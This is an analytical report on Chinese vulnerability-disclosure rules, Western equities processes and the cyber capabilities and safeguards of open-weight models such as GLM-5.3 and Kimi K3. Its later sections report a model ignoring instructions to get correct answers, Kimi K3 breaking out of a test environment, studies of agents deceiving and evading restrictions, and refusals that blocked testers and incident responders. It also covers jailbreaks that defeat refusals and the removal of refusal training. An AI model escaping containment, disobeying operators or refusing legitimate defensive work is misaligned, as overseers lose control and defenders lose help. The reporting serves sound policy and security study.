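The oldest study of the question, Recorded Future's *China’s Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications*, compares publication dates in CNNVD, the MSS database, and the American national database. On average, CNNVD listed a flaw 13 days after public disclosure, against 33 days for the American database. But among 17,940 flaws in both databases, the study identifies 268 that appeared in the American database within six days but took 28 days or more to appear in CNNVD. Of these late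 entries, 43% were high-severity, compared with about a third of all flaws. Recorded Future concludes that the MSS probably held entries back while it considered using the flaws.

CNNVD took 57 days to list one Microsoft Office flaw. During that time, a suspected Chinese group used the flaw against analysts at Russian and Central Asian financial firms. The longest delay, 236 days, was for a Shanghai company's phone software, which sent users' text messages and call logs to servers in China.

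These delays all count from the date of public disclosure. Microsoft had already published its patch for the Office flaw when CNNVD's delay began, so the delay kept a warning from Chinese readers but gave the MSS no early knowledge of the flaw.

The statistics are also weaker than they look. Malware linked to Chinese groups exploited 32 of the flaws that Recorded Future studied, and the American database listed 31 of them first, which Recorded Future considers almost impossible by chance. But CNNVD listed 30 of the 32 within six days of disclosure, so it could not have held those back for long. Recorded Future also checked 13 flaws linked to the Equation Group, a hacking team associated with the NSA, and the American database listed 11 of those first. The MSS had no obvious reason to protect the NSA's operations, so the American database may be faster to list flaws that attackers use heavily.

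CNNVD's later changes to its records are harder to explain innocently. Recorded Future's *China Altered Public Vulnerability Data to Conceal MSS Influence* reports that by February 2018 CNNVD had backdated 267 of the 268 late entries by an average of 57 days, which erased the delays. CNNVD had also backdated 72 of 75 newer late entries. Recorded Future sampled other entries and found no changes.

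Someone at CNNVD had evidently identified the entries that looked bad and altered them. Recorded Future treats this as an implicit admission that the MSS vets flaws for its own operations. The changes are good evidence that the database's managers wanted to hide the delays, but embarrassment over slow work would also explain that. The two studies support the view that an intelligence service interfered with public warnings, but they do not show that state hackers got flaws before they were fixed.

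### The iPhone exploit at the 2018 Tianfu Cup

The strongest example of state hackers using flaws before they were fixed predates the 2021 rules. In November 2018, Qixun Zhao, a researcher at 360, won $200,000 at the first Tianfu Cup in Chengdu, held the year after the ban on travel to foreign contests. He demonstrated an exploit, which he called Chaos, that let a web page take over an up-to-date iPhone. Apple fixed the flaws in January 2019.

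That August, Google researchers described a set of websites that had been silently hacking visitors' iPhones, and one of the exploits closely resembled Zhao's. Later press reports identified the targets as Uyghurs, the mostly Muslim minority that the Chinese state has detained in large numbers. In 2021 MIT Technology Review reported that American intelligence had concluded the exploit was Chaos, and that the attackers had used it before Apple's fix. Zhao denied involvement and told the magazine he could not remember who had received his code.

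Independent discovery is a weak explanation here. Apple credited a Google researcher alongside Zhao for a flaw in the iPhone's kernel, so other people could find it. But two teams that find the same flaw will rarely write the same exploit, and the American conclusion was about the exploit. If that conclusion is right, somebody leaked, sold or handed over Zhao's code. The public cannot fully verify the match, because the magazine relied on unnamed sources.

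Files from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, leaked in February 2024. According to Benincasa's reading of the messages in them, staff discussed flaws from the Tianfu Cup as something that the Ministry of Public Security received and could pass on to contractors. This is evidence that state hackers could get flaws this way, though nobody has tied the messages to the iPhone attacks.

The iPhone case is strong evidence that a flaw was used before it was fixed, and it makes it very likely that somebody working for the state had access to the flaw by then. This happened almost three years before the 2021 rules required companies to report anything to MIIT, so repealing those rules would not stop state hackers from getting flaws this way.

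### Microsoft's 2022 claim and the yearly counts

In its annual defence report of November 2022, Microsoft said hackers based in China had used more zero-days over the previous year. It thought the increase "likely" reflected the first full year of the new reporting rules.

Its most striking example was a flaw in Exchange, Microsoft's email server, which a contestant demonstrated at the Tianfu Cup in mid-October 2021. Microsoft saw attackers using the flaw within days, before it released a patch on 9 November. The state had a clear opportunity to learn of the flaw, but the likely source was again the contest, not a company's report to MIIT.

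Some of Microsoft's other examples fit its explanation badly. SolarWinds, an American software company, fixed one of the listed flaws in July 2021. By August, attackers were exploiting another, in a password tool from the Indian-founded company Zoho. The rules took effect on 1 September, so the attackers can't have learned of either flaw through them.

The yearly counts don't show a clear jump either. Mandiant, which Google later bought, attributed eight zero-days to Chinese groups in 2021 and seven in 2022. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) gives Google's figures as 12 for 2023, five for 2024 and at least 10 for 2025. The numbers are small and fluctuate, so whether they appear to show an increase depends on whether the comparison starts in 2023 or 2024.

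The counts are also incomplete. Google tracked 90 zero-days in 2025, but Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states* reports that Google could attribute only 42 of them and firmly assigned seven to China. The remaining Chinese cases are presumably less certain. Charrier and colleagues warn that they can count only attacks that somebody has detected and disclosed. Chinese groups favour routers and security appliances, which usually can't run the software that detects intruders, so the real Chinese number may well be higher. American companies do most of the counting, and they are less likely to catch or publicise American operations.

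A zero-day count is evidence that attackers used unpatched flaws, but it doesn't show where they got them. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, told Cybersecurity Dive that Chinese groups have "a significant zero-day development ecosystem" spanning industry, universities and government. Some of these flaws may never pass through a database. Charrier and colleagues describe another possible source. In a 2025 campaign, Chinese-linked hackers broke into technology companies and took material that may have included source code. With that code, they could look for new flaws without waiting for anyone to report them.

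### The SharePoint attacks

Attacks on Microsoft's SharePoint in July 2025 came closer to exposing a leak. Organisations use SharePoint to store documents such as procurement data, internal memos and legal filings, according to The Record's *Three hacking groups, two vulnerabilities and all eyes on China*. In May, a researcher from the Vietnamese company Viettel had demonstrated a serious attack on it at Pwn2Own, a contest in Berlin. Microsoft released its first patches on 8 July.

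Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) says that attackers appear to have tried to exploit the flaws as early as 7 July. They included two groups that Microsoft identifies as Chinese state hackers. A third group, which Microsoft places in China with moderate confidence, later used the flaws to spread ransomware.

Suspicion fell on the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), through which Microsoft tells security companies about flaws shortly before a patch so that they can prepare defences for their customers. Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here* says that about a dozen members were Chinese. According to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Probes MAPP Leak After Chinese Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws*, the first attempts to exploit the SharePoint flaws came hours after some members received the details. Breached.company's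 *The SharePoint Hack That Changed Global Cybersecurity*, a less reliable source, dates the last two rounds of notices to 3 and 7 July. It also quotes Dustin Childs of Trend Micro, the company that runs Pwn2Own, who was sure there had been a leak somewhere.

Microsoft investigated, and that month it cut back early warnings to members in "countries where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments", a spokesperson said in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). Members could previously receive proof-of-concept code, but Chinese members now get a general written description when the patch comes out. The cutback was a sensible precaution, but Microsoft does not appear to have published a finding that any member leaked the flaws.

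Other explanations are possible. People at Viettel, Trend Micro and Microsoft had known the details for seven weeks, and an intruder could have stolen them from any of the three. Any skilled team could also have learned where to look from the news that SharePoint had been hacked at Pwn2Own. The later attacks can be explained without a leak, because the first patches were incomplete and attackers could study them to find a way around the fixes. Only the attempts on 7 July, one day before the patches, raise suspicion of a leak.

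Even if a Chinese member was responsible, the 2021 rules may not have been the reason. A company might have sent the flaw to CNNVD to fill a quota, or shared it with a business partner. The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025) points to Qi An Xin, a MAPP member with a 13% stake in the hacking contractor i-Soon.

Mei Danowski, who studies the Chinese security industry, defends Microsoft's choice of partners. She told The Wire China that Venustech and NSFOCUS are long-established companies with large global businesses, and that working with them is reasonable if they are not on a sanctions list. Her argument is fair, since companies that protect millions of Chinese computers need to know what to block. But even reputable companies must meet their obligations in China. NSFOCUS also contributed findings to Z.ai's ledger, so the same problem applies to flaws that AI models find.

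In the SharePoint case, hackers probably used the flaws one day before the patch, and Chinese companies had an opportunity to pass on the details. The claim that the hackers got those details through MAPP is an inference from the timing.

### BlueMoon and the race to read a patch

State hackers can also exploit flaws before they are fixed, even without a secret report. Proofpoint's *Once in a BlueMoon* (2026) describes an exploit kit that four espionage groups used from 28 August 2026 against American aerospace firms, Southeast Asian organisations and others. The first was APT31, which American prosecutors link to the MSS in Hubei province. Proofpoint suspects that two of the others are also Chinese and has not attributed the fourth.

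BlueMoon attacked the Chrome browser through two flaws that its developers had already fixed in the public source code. One fix appeared there on 7 August but did not reach ordinary users until 3 September. For almost four weeks, anyone could read the fix, work out the flaw and attack people who had no update to install.

This gap used to be fairly safe because few attackers could turn a fix into an exploit so quickly. *Multiple Chinese hacking groups seen using identical Chrome zero-day exploit* (Martin, 2026) quotes Mark Kelly, a researcher at Proofpoint, as saying that this "seems to no longer be the case". He thinks AI helps, because models are good at turning fixes into exploits when the code is open. Partly for this reason, Google began moving Chrome to a two-week release cycle on 8 September.

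Kelly is certain that the groups did not develop the kit separately, because even the comments and variable names in the code matched. Martin mentions the government, a shared contractor and a commercial market as possible suppliers, but Proofpoint couldn't tell which it was. Whichever it was, the speed is worrying, because if one group received an early report from a state database, several others might have an exploit for the flaw within a week.

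The kit also contained a zero-day that worked only on older versions of Windows. The file that carried it dates from 2025, so somebody had probably kept the exploit for months. Its origin is unknown. It could have come from a report to a Chinese agency, but equally from a hacker's own research or a private sale.

Faster attacks make timing less useful as evidence of a leak. *Chinese Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day* (Coker, 2026) reports that Chinese groups exploited one critical flaw, React2Shell, within a day. 88% of the vulnerabilities exploited in the first half of 2026 were attacked within 48 hours of disclosure. An attack on the day after a patch used to suggest advance notice, but now the attacker may simply have used a good AI model to build it in an evening.

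### Has any case involved a flaw that AI found?

There is no public case in which an AI model found a flaw, a Chinese team reported it to the state, and state hackers then used it before the fix.

The nearest example involves criminals. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first zero-day exploit that Google believed an attacker had developed with AI. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the exploit bypassed two-factor login in a popular open-source administration tool. Google had high confidence that a model had helped find the flaw and build the attack. The code included an invented severity score, a detail that a language model would add but a human hacker would not bother with. The group planned a mass attack, but Google told the tool's maker, which released a patch.

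*Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI framework that exploited flaws without human input. Those flaws already had patches, so the case shows fast exploitation rather than knowledge of flaws before they were fixed. BlueMoon also had signs of AI assistance, including a handover document of the kind AI agents use between sessions. But Proofpoint found no conclusive proof, and any AI help was probably in building exploits from published patches.

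Chinese state groups seem to be using models to look for flaws. Infosecurity Magazine cites evidence that they have used DeepSeek for this. It also cites Google research describing hackers who told a model to act as a senior security auditor or gave it collections of past vulnerabilities. In the same article, Colin Ferris of the security company Silverfort cautions against judging everything the Chinese state can do by what researchers saw in one operation.

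This partly weakens the critics' case, because a state that can run a strong model on open-source code has less need of other people's reports. But a report from a company such as 360 is still useful, because the company may have already removed the false alarms and included a working demonstration of the flaw.

SecurityWeek reports that 360 claims to have found flaws around this year's Tianfu Cup, including more than 50 of high severity, in products such as Windows, Office and Android. These are the AI-assisted findings most worth watching, given what happened to the iPhone exploit in 2018 and the Exchange flaw in 2021. SecurityWeek reports no attack that used them.

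### The American equities process

Western governments also keep some flaws secret. The United States uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide which ones. Its charter, which the White House published in November 2017, applies to flaws that a federal agency has discovered or acquired and that are not publicly known.

1. The agency submits the flaw to a secretariat at the NSA as soon as practicable and recommends either disclosing it or keeping it.
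2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies in the process within one business day.
3. Agencies with an interest in the flaw have five business days to agree or object. If one objects, their experts have seven business days to seek agreement.
4. If they fail, the Equities Review Board decides, by majority vote if necessary. The board has members from ten departments and agencies, including the CIA, the Defense Department, Homeland Security and Commerce.
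5. An agency that disagrees with the outcome can take the matter to the National Security Council.
6. If the decision is to disclose, an agency tells the software's maker, within seven business days where possible. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board reviews it every year.

The board weighs how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw and how much harm it could do. It sets these against the flaw's value for spying, policing or military operations. It also considers the effects on American companies and foreign relations.

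The charter makes a large exception for flaws that an agency cannot disclose because of an agreement with a foreign government or a private company. An agency that buys an exploit under a secrecy contract could therefore withhold a flaw that the board would otherwise have disclosed.

For years the only public figure came from the NSA, which said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. The remaining 9% could include the most dangerous ones. According to the first official annual count, published in early 2025, the US government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023. Agencies had considered ten of those in earlier years and presumably kept them at first. The count omits how many flaws the government still holds, so outsiders cannot calculate the share it discloses.

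Keeping a flaw can go badly wrong. The NSA used a Windows exploit called EternalBlue for years before a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch in March, after a warning from the agency, but many organisations had not installed it. In May the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue to spread around the world and disrupted British hospitals. (Recorded Future wrongly connects WannaCry with the Office flaw that CNNVD listed late.)

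### The British process

GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, published its own equities process in November 2018. A panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies considers each flaw first. If the panel doesn't agree to disclose, the case goes to an Equity Board with members from other parts of government. Its chair usually comes from the National Cyber Security Centre, GCHQ's defensive arm. The hardest cases can go to the director of GCHQ and then to the Foreign Secretary.

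Officials' stated starting point is that disclosing a flaw serves the national interest. They weigh whether anyone can fix the flaw, how much the agencies need it and how much harm it could do to British users. They review each retained flaw at least once a year, and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, oversees the process. The process does not cover some flaws, such as those in products the maker no longer supports or those an allied agency has already considered.

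Britain's commissioner provides an outside check on the agencies, which the American board does not have. But neither GCHQ nor the commissioner regularly publishes how many flaws the agencies disclose or keep, so the public can't judge how often the agencies follow their default of disclosing them.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of hardware and software sold in the EU to report "actively exploited" vulnerabilities. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in somebody's system without permission. Manufacturers don't have to report flaws that nobody has exploited.

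The deadlines run from the moment the manufacturer becomes aware of the exploitation:

- an early warning within 24 hours;
- a fuller notification within 72 hours, with general information about the flaw and any protective measures;
- a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available.

Manufacturers must also report severe security incidents that affect their products. They send all reports through one platform to a national computer emergency team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team normally passes each report to its counterparts in other countries where people use the product, but in exceptional cases it can delay this for security reasons. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

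Suppose a company in Shenzhen sells firewalls in Germany, and a researcher tells it about a flaw on a Monday morning. It must report the flaw to MIIT by Wednesday morning, but it doesn't yet have to report it in Europe. On Friday the company learns that criminals are using the flaw to break into its customers' firewalls. It has until Saturday to warn the European authorities and until Monday to send them the details. MIIT would have known about the flaw for at least two days before the company had to tell the European authorities.

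The European reporting duty has drawn some of the same criticism as the Chinese one. In October 2023, more than 50 security specialists signed an open letter warning that the draft would give governments a collection of unpatched flaws that spies could misuse or thieves could steal. They wanted an explicit ban on using the reports for intelligence or offensive work, which the final law does not appear to contain. Their concern is reasonable, because some national response teams are close to intelligence agencies. Spain's CCN-CERT, for example, belongs to the country's intelligence service, although a government can designate a different team to receive the reports.

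### A difference in kind or in degree?

| | China | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Product providers; CNNVD's support units under their membership terms | Federal agencies, on flaws they hold | Intelligence agencies, on flaws they hold | Manufacturers |
| Trigger | The provider learns of a flaw in its product | The flaw is new to the agency and not public | An agency identifies a flaw that the process covers | Evidence that attackers are using the flaw |
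| Deadline | Two days | As soon as practicable, then fixed steps in business days | No published deadline | 24 hours, 72 hours and 14 days after a remedy |
| Does an intelligence service see it? | Yes for CNNVD; MIIT's reports have a route to the MSS | Yes; the NSA runs the secretariat and the CIA has a vote | Yes; GCHQ runs the process | Not by design, but it depends on the country |
| Published statistics | No count of reports passed on or kept | Yearly number disclosed, but not the number kept | No regular totals | ENISA owes a trends report every two years |

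The EU's duty is the most like China's on paper, since both laws require private companies to report flaws on short deadlines. But the EU's duty covers flaws that at least one attacker already has, while China's also covers flaws that may be known only to the company and a single researcher. Those are much more valuable to a spy.

The American and British rules cover flaws that the government already holds. They don't require Google to tell the NSA about a bug that a Google engineer finds in Chrome. An American agency has to discover the flaw, buy it or get it some other way, while Chinese law requires the company that made the product to report it to MIIT. China therefore differs in kind from all three in how the state obtains flaws.

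Once an intelligence service has a flaw, China differs from the United States and Britain only in degree. The MSS, the NSA and GCHQ all have reasons to keep some flaws, and all decide in secret. A flaw kept by any of them can leave a hospital exposed to ransomware. But the Americans and British have written criteria, regular reviews and officials with a duty to argue for disclosure. Outsiders have few ways to check how well these work, but China has not even published a procedure.

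The NSA's EternalBlue exploit caused more documented damage than any flaw known to have passed through MIIT, which is a good argument against American complacency. Foreign software makers still need to know who will read their vulnerability reports before a patch is ready.

### The dates that would settle the matter

To show that the reporting system supplies state hackers, an investigator would need five dates for each flaw:

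- when somebody confirmed it;
- when a state body received a report;
- when the maker or maintainer received one;
- when users could first install a fix;
- when the first known attack took place.

Suppose a company reports a flaw to MIIT on 1 March, hackers exploit it on 8 March and the maker releases a fix on 30 March. The timing would be suspicious, though the hackers might have found the flaw themselves. If this happened with 20 flaws, but rarely with similar flaws that no Chinese agency knew about, coincidence would be a poor explanation. An attack before 1 March would suggest that the hackers did not learn of the flaw from the company's report.

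The comparison group is essential because Chinese hacking groups use zero-days from many sources, and some will overlap with reported flaws by chance. The investigator would also need to exclude attacks that followed a public fix, as BlueMoon did. The date of the first attack is always uncertain, since a careful intruder may have been inside a network for months before anyone noticed.

Microsoft could do much of this now. It knows when Chinese researchers report flaws to it, when it warns MAPP members and, from its own security products, when many attacks begin. If it files reports with MIIT, it knows those dates too. It could also compare attacks before and after its July 2025 restriction. If Chinese groups now attack Microsoft products less often in the days before a patch, a leak from MAPP becomes a more likely explanation for the earlier attacks. There will be few cases, so one year's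 figures would not be enough.

The best AI-found flaws for testing this are 360's entries from this year's Tianfu Cup and the findings on Z.ai's ledger. Software makers can give the dates they received those reports and released fixes without revealing anything useful to attackers. Only the Chinese agencies and the companies that report to them can say when the state first knew of the flaws.

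## Do Chinese safeguards hold once a model can be downloaded?

Dates can help only with flaws that somebody reported. A hacker who downloads a capable model can search for flaws without seeing any report, and then the only obstacles are the safeguards that came with the download.

In practice, these safeguards consist of refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Outside testers have found that this training does little to stop even unaltered copies of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 from building exploits.

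### Government tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

The most detailed public test of a Chinese model's safeguards is *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the American testing centre CAISI. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers, so it tested the same model that any other user would get.

CAISI sent GLM-5.2 30 requests with a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, and publicly known tricks for getting round refusals did little to change that. CAISI then set it ten exploit-building tasks from ExploitBench, with up to 300 turns each, and it never refused. The tasks had no stated malicious purpose, and a maintainer who wanted to know how urgent a bug was might ask for the same work.

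GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks set by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. These tasks were presumably closer to CAISI's exploit-building tasks than to its openly malicious requests.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its refusal training intact. Users who run the model themselves can remove the refusals, so CAISI treats its results as a minimum for how easily people could misuse it.

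CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. GLM-5.2 completed 21.4% of the steps on ExploitBench, compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview and 40.7% for GPT-5.5, both tested with their server-side safeguards off. Z.ai's own figure for GLM-5.2 was 24.4%, and the small difference is some reason to trust the company's figures for GLM-5.3 on the same benchmark.

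Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also compared open models with older closed ones in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from work for a technically trained beginner to work for an expert with ten years' experience. On these tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks on whole networks, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Open models from the first nine months of 2025 had trailed closed ones by six to ten months.

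AISI considers the network result weaker because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks to test models on. It also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. But GLM-5.2 had only caught up with models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps AISI had measured. AISI warned that its results didn't show whether open models would make the same jump.

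AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together and published the results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot uploaded the weights. One test, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, and the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended networks by itself once someone directs it to and gives it initial access. A real company would be harder to attack, because the simulated one has no active defenders and the testers deliberately built a route through it.

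Kimi K3 never ran arbitrary code on any of the 41 browser flaws in ExploitBench. Its safeguards did not prevent it from trying.

### GLM-5.3 and the April models

CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. It found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber tasks, but about four months behind the leading American systems, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, four months before GLM-5.3 launched in August.

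Anthropic's own test puts GLM-5.3 at a similar level to Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, write that Mythos Preview was the first model to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without help, and that GLM-5.3 is strong at this too. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). The difference of six attempts could easily be due to chance. Z.ai's figure of 54.4% for GLM-5.3 looks much higher because it counts steps rather than complete exploits.

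Other results from the same work suggest that GLM-5.3 is a real improvement over GLM-5.2. On 100 tasks from a private Anthropic benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in four, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 succeeded in none. Researchers using GLM-5.3 also found exploitable flaws in a browser engine, in wireless and graphics drivers, and in software for network devices. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, combined two publicly known flaws into a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of model time, and cost $20.40.

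Fasano and colleagues also report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, and that the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and restricts access to its own strongest models, so it benefits if customers and governments consider open rivals dangerous. The near tie with Mythos Preview supports Anthropic's case for restriction but doesn't help it sell Mythos, and CAISI's estimate broadly agrees with that result. The claim about Claude's safeguards is more flattering to Anthropic and harder to check. Anyone can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the tests on it, but Anthropic decides who may test Claude and on what terms.

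Irregular, an AI security research firm, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. The model had to choose a route, coordinate interdependent steps and recover from failures. It completed three of the 13 attacks at least once each and refused none, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular had never seen a stronger result from an open-weight model. However, these figures don't show how often the attacks failed, which matters because a defender's monitoring might catch an intruder who has to try again.

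OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment by Irregular. The Straits Times notes that the tests were not identical, so the scores don't reliably measure the gap. The same is true of the score for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which completed 12 of 12, according to Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*. The improvement among open models is easier to see. In August, two months before the GLM-5.3 result, Kimi K3 became the first open model to complete one of Irregular's scenarios, Realtid reports.

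| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | American models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, share of steps completed | 21% to 24% | 32% | 54%, by Z.ai's own count | 57% (Mythos Preview) |
| "The Last Ones", average step reached out of 32 | 11 | 17 | – | 28.5 (most capable models) |
| Irregular's attack scenarios completed at least once | – | 1 | 3 of 13 | 9 of 10 (Astra) and 12 of 12 (Argon), in tests that were not identical |
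| Complete browser exploits in 410 attempts | – | – | 50 | 56 (Mythos Preview) |

### Memorised code and broken instructions

Irregular also inserted flaws into open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to the answer. Closed models also reconstruct code this way. A model that can recall the original code can spot what the testers changed. Recall helps much less with finding a flaw that has been in the original for years, so these tests may overstate a model's ability to discover flaws.

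In another test, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory. The model repeatedly did so anyway and reached correct answers that way. A defender who told the same model to examine one server and leave the rest of the network alone might find that it ignored that instruction too.

According to Ding and Anderson, Kimi K3 broke out of an AISI testing environment but did not try to breach other companies' websites. By September, Reuters had counted at least 20 studies that documented deception, concealed failures or attempts to get round restrictions by agents using Chinese models, but it found no evidence that any of these agents had independently escaped its operators' control. The Kimi K3 incident comes close to a counterexample, although it happened during a government test.

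When people run a downloaded model, they have to contain it themselves. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists what this involves: access controls, logging, monitoring, simulated attacks and enforcement of the organisation's own rules. A large bank has staff for this, but a small clinic probably doesn't.

### Documented misuse

Hackers working for the Chinese state already use Chinese models. TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, says that state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and malware development, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The timing suggests that AI contributed to the increase, but the groups may also have hired more people or received new orders in the same period.

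TeamT5 identified DeepSeek's models from scripts and logs that it obtained from the hackers' operations. It links three groups to the models with different degrees of confidence:

- Grimfengxi used DeepSeek to write exploit code.
- Teleboyi used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains.
- Huapi attacked a Taiwanese company's email system with a Chinese model that was "likely" DeepSeek.

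TeamT5 admits it couldn't always tell which model a group had used. CrowdStrike's finding that hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries is harder to assess, because Ding and Anderson do not explain how the company identified the model.

Neither report establishes whether the hackers ran downloaded copies or used DeepSeek's online service. DeepSeek could close hackers' accounts on the online service and improve its filters, but it could do nothing about downloaded copies. TeamT5 says the hackers like DeepSeek partly because they can customise it, which suggests that at least some use copies.

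Cost also matters to hackers. TeamT5 had found no attack that used Kimi K3, which it thinks is too expensive for them to run. By AISI's figures, one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro did worse on that test, but a hacker who only wants to sort internet addresses doesn't need the best model. Restricting the strongest models would therefore not affect most of this routine work.

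Hackers have misused American models too. TeamT5 says the group Slime22 used Anthropic's Claude Code to move around inside a Taiwanese technology company's systems. CyCraft, another security firm, found that a small Chinese start-up selling hacking software had used ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank. CyCraft could identify the model because thousands of the start-up's screenshots were on a publicly accessible shared drive. In 2025 Anthropic said that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies.

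These cases don't show which kind of model hackers misuse more. Anthropic and OpenAI can watch for suspicious use of their services and publish what they catch. Researchers usually detect misuse of a downloaded model only when hackers leave files behind, so they probably miss much more of it.

Criminals took an interest in GLM-5.2 within about a week of its release. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios that people on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get it to help with hacking. But he said much of the AI-written malware researchers had seen in real attacks wasn't very good, because most attackers lacked the skill to use the models well. He was speaking in June, before GLM-5.3, and when a model completes more of an attack by itself, its user needs less skill.

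### What refusals cost defenders

SaferAI also tried to run its cyber test on Claude Opus 4.7, but the model refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the test. That is reassuring for a safety tester, but similar refusals seriously hindered Hugging Face in July, when it had to turn to GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack on its systems.

The weak refusals that worry CAISI were an advantage for Hugging Face here, but this is only one case, and the company has far more expertise in running open models than most victims of an attack.

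Graphistry, which tests models on investigations of attacks, told Axios that GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model it would recommend to people who wanted results close to those of the best closed models. AISI says users can adapt an open model to a particular task and rely on a version that no provider can change or withdraw.

### Delaying the weights

Delaying a model's upload keeps attackers from running or altering their own copies in the meantime. Z.ai's two-week delay did little harm to defenders, since only those who needed to run GLM-5.3 privately had to wait.

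The two-week delay also gave maintainers little time for repairs. Z.ai could use the delay to strengthen the model's internal safeguards. Irregular tested the weights Z.ai officially released afterward, and the model refused none of Irregular's attack tasks.

Z.ai has a partial defence. According to Baptista and Chen, it designed its safeguards to distinguish harmful activity from legitimate work such as fixing bugs, teaching and authorised security testing. Work on a simulated network may well look like authorised testing, and a model that refused it would be useless to many professionals. Realtid also reports that GLM-5.3 refused Anthropic's requests when they were openly malicious. The refusal training therefore has some effect, but it gives little protection against an attacker who makes even a modest effort.

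The safeguards lose even this value if someone alters the model. AISI says that people with access to the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. Anthropic's researchers made an altered copy of GLM-5.3 that refused less and still performed most of its normal tasks, according to Kumari. Delaying the release of the weights can only postpone such changes.

A longer delay would help more. AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, and holding back the weights for six months would more than double a four-month lag. But a six-month-old model is hard to sell, and the delay would achieve little if Moonshot or DeepSeek published an equally capable model in the meantime. A hospital that can't send its code to an outside service could also lose its best chance to look for flaws during those six months.

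### Removing attack material from training

A model trained to refuse requests for exploits may still be able to write them, so an attacker only needs to weaken the refusals. If the model never learned to write exploits because attack material was left out of its training, the attacker has to teach it. That takes data, computing power and some skill, which many criminals lack.

Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, called this approach "a good balance between cost and effectiveness" but said that no method could remove all the risk. Ding and Anderson do not report how much of the reduction in the recent Tencent and Moonshot models came from removing material and how much from refusals, which are much easier to undo.

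Defenders would also lose something if models were trained without attack code. Hugging Face's investigators had to read an attacker's code, and a model that had never seen such code might not recognise what it did. Tencent and Moonshot could leave out exploit-building and keep the ability to find and repair flaws, but these skills overlap, because understanding exactly why a piece of memory is unsafe is a good start on attacking it.

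The overlap also limits what removal can achieve. Much of what a model needs to find a flaw comes from ordinary code and documentation, which a developer can't leave out of a coding model. A user could also supply some of the missing knowledge with the request.

Training can add offensive ability quickly. Z.ai reports that further training of the same base model more than doubled its ExploitBench score between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, within about two months. Another organisation could in principle do the same to a reduced model from Tencent or Moonshot. It would need good training tasks and a lot of computing power, so a state could manage it more easily than a ransomware gang. But once one group had retrained the model, it could publish the result for anyone to download.

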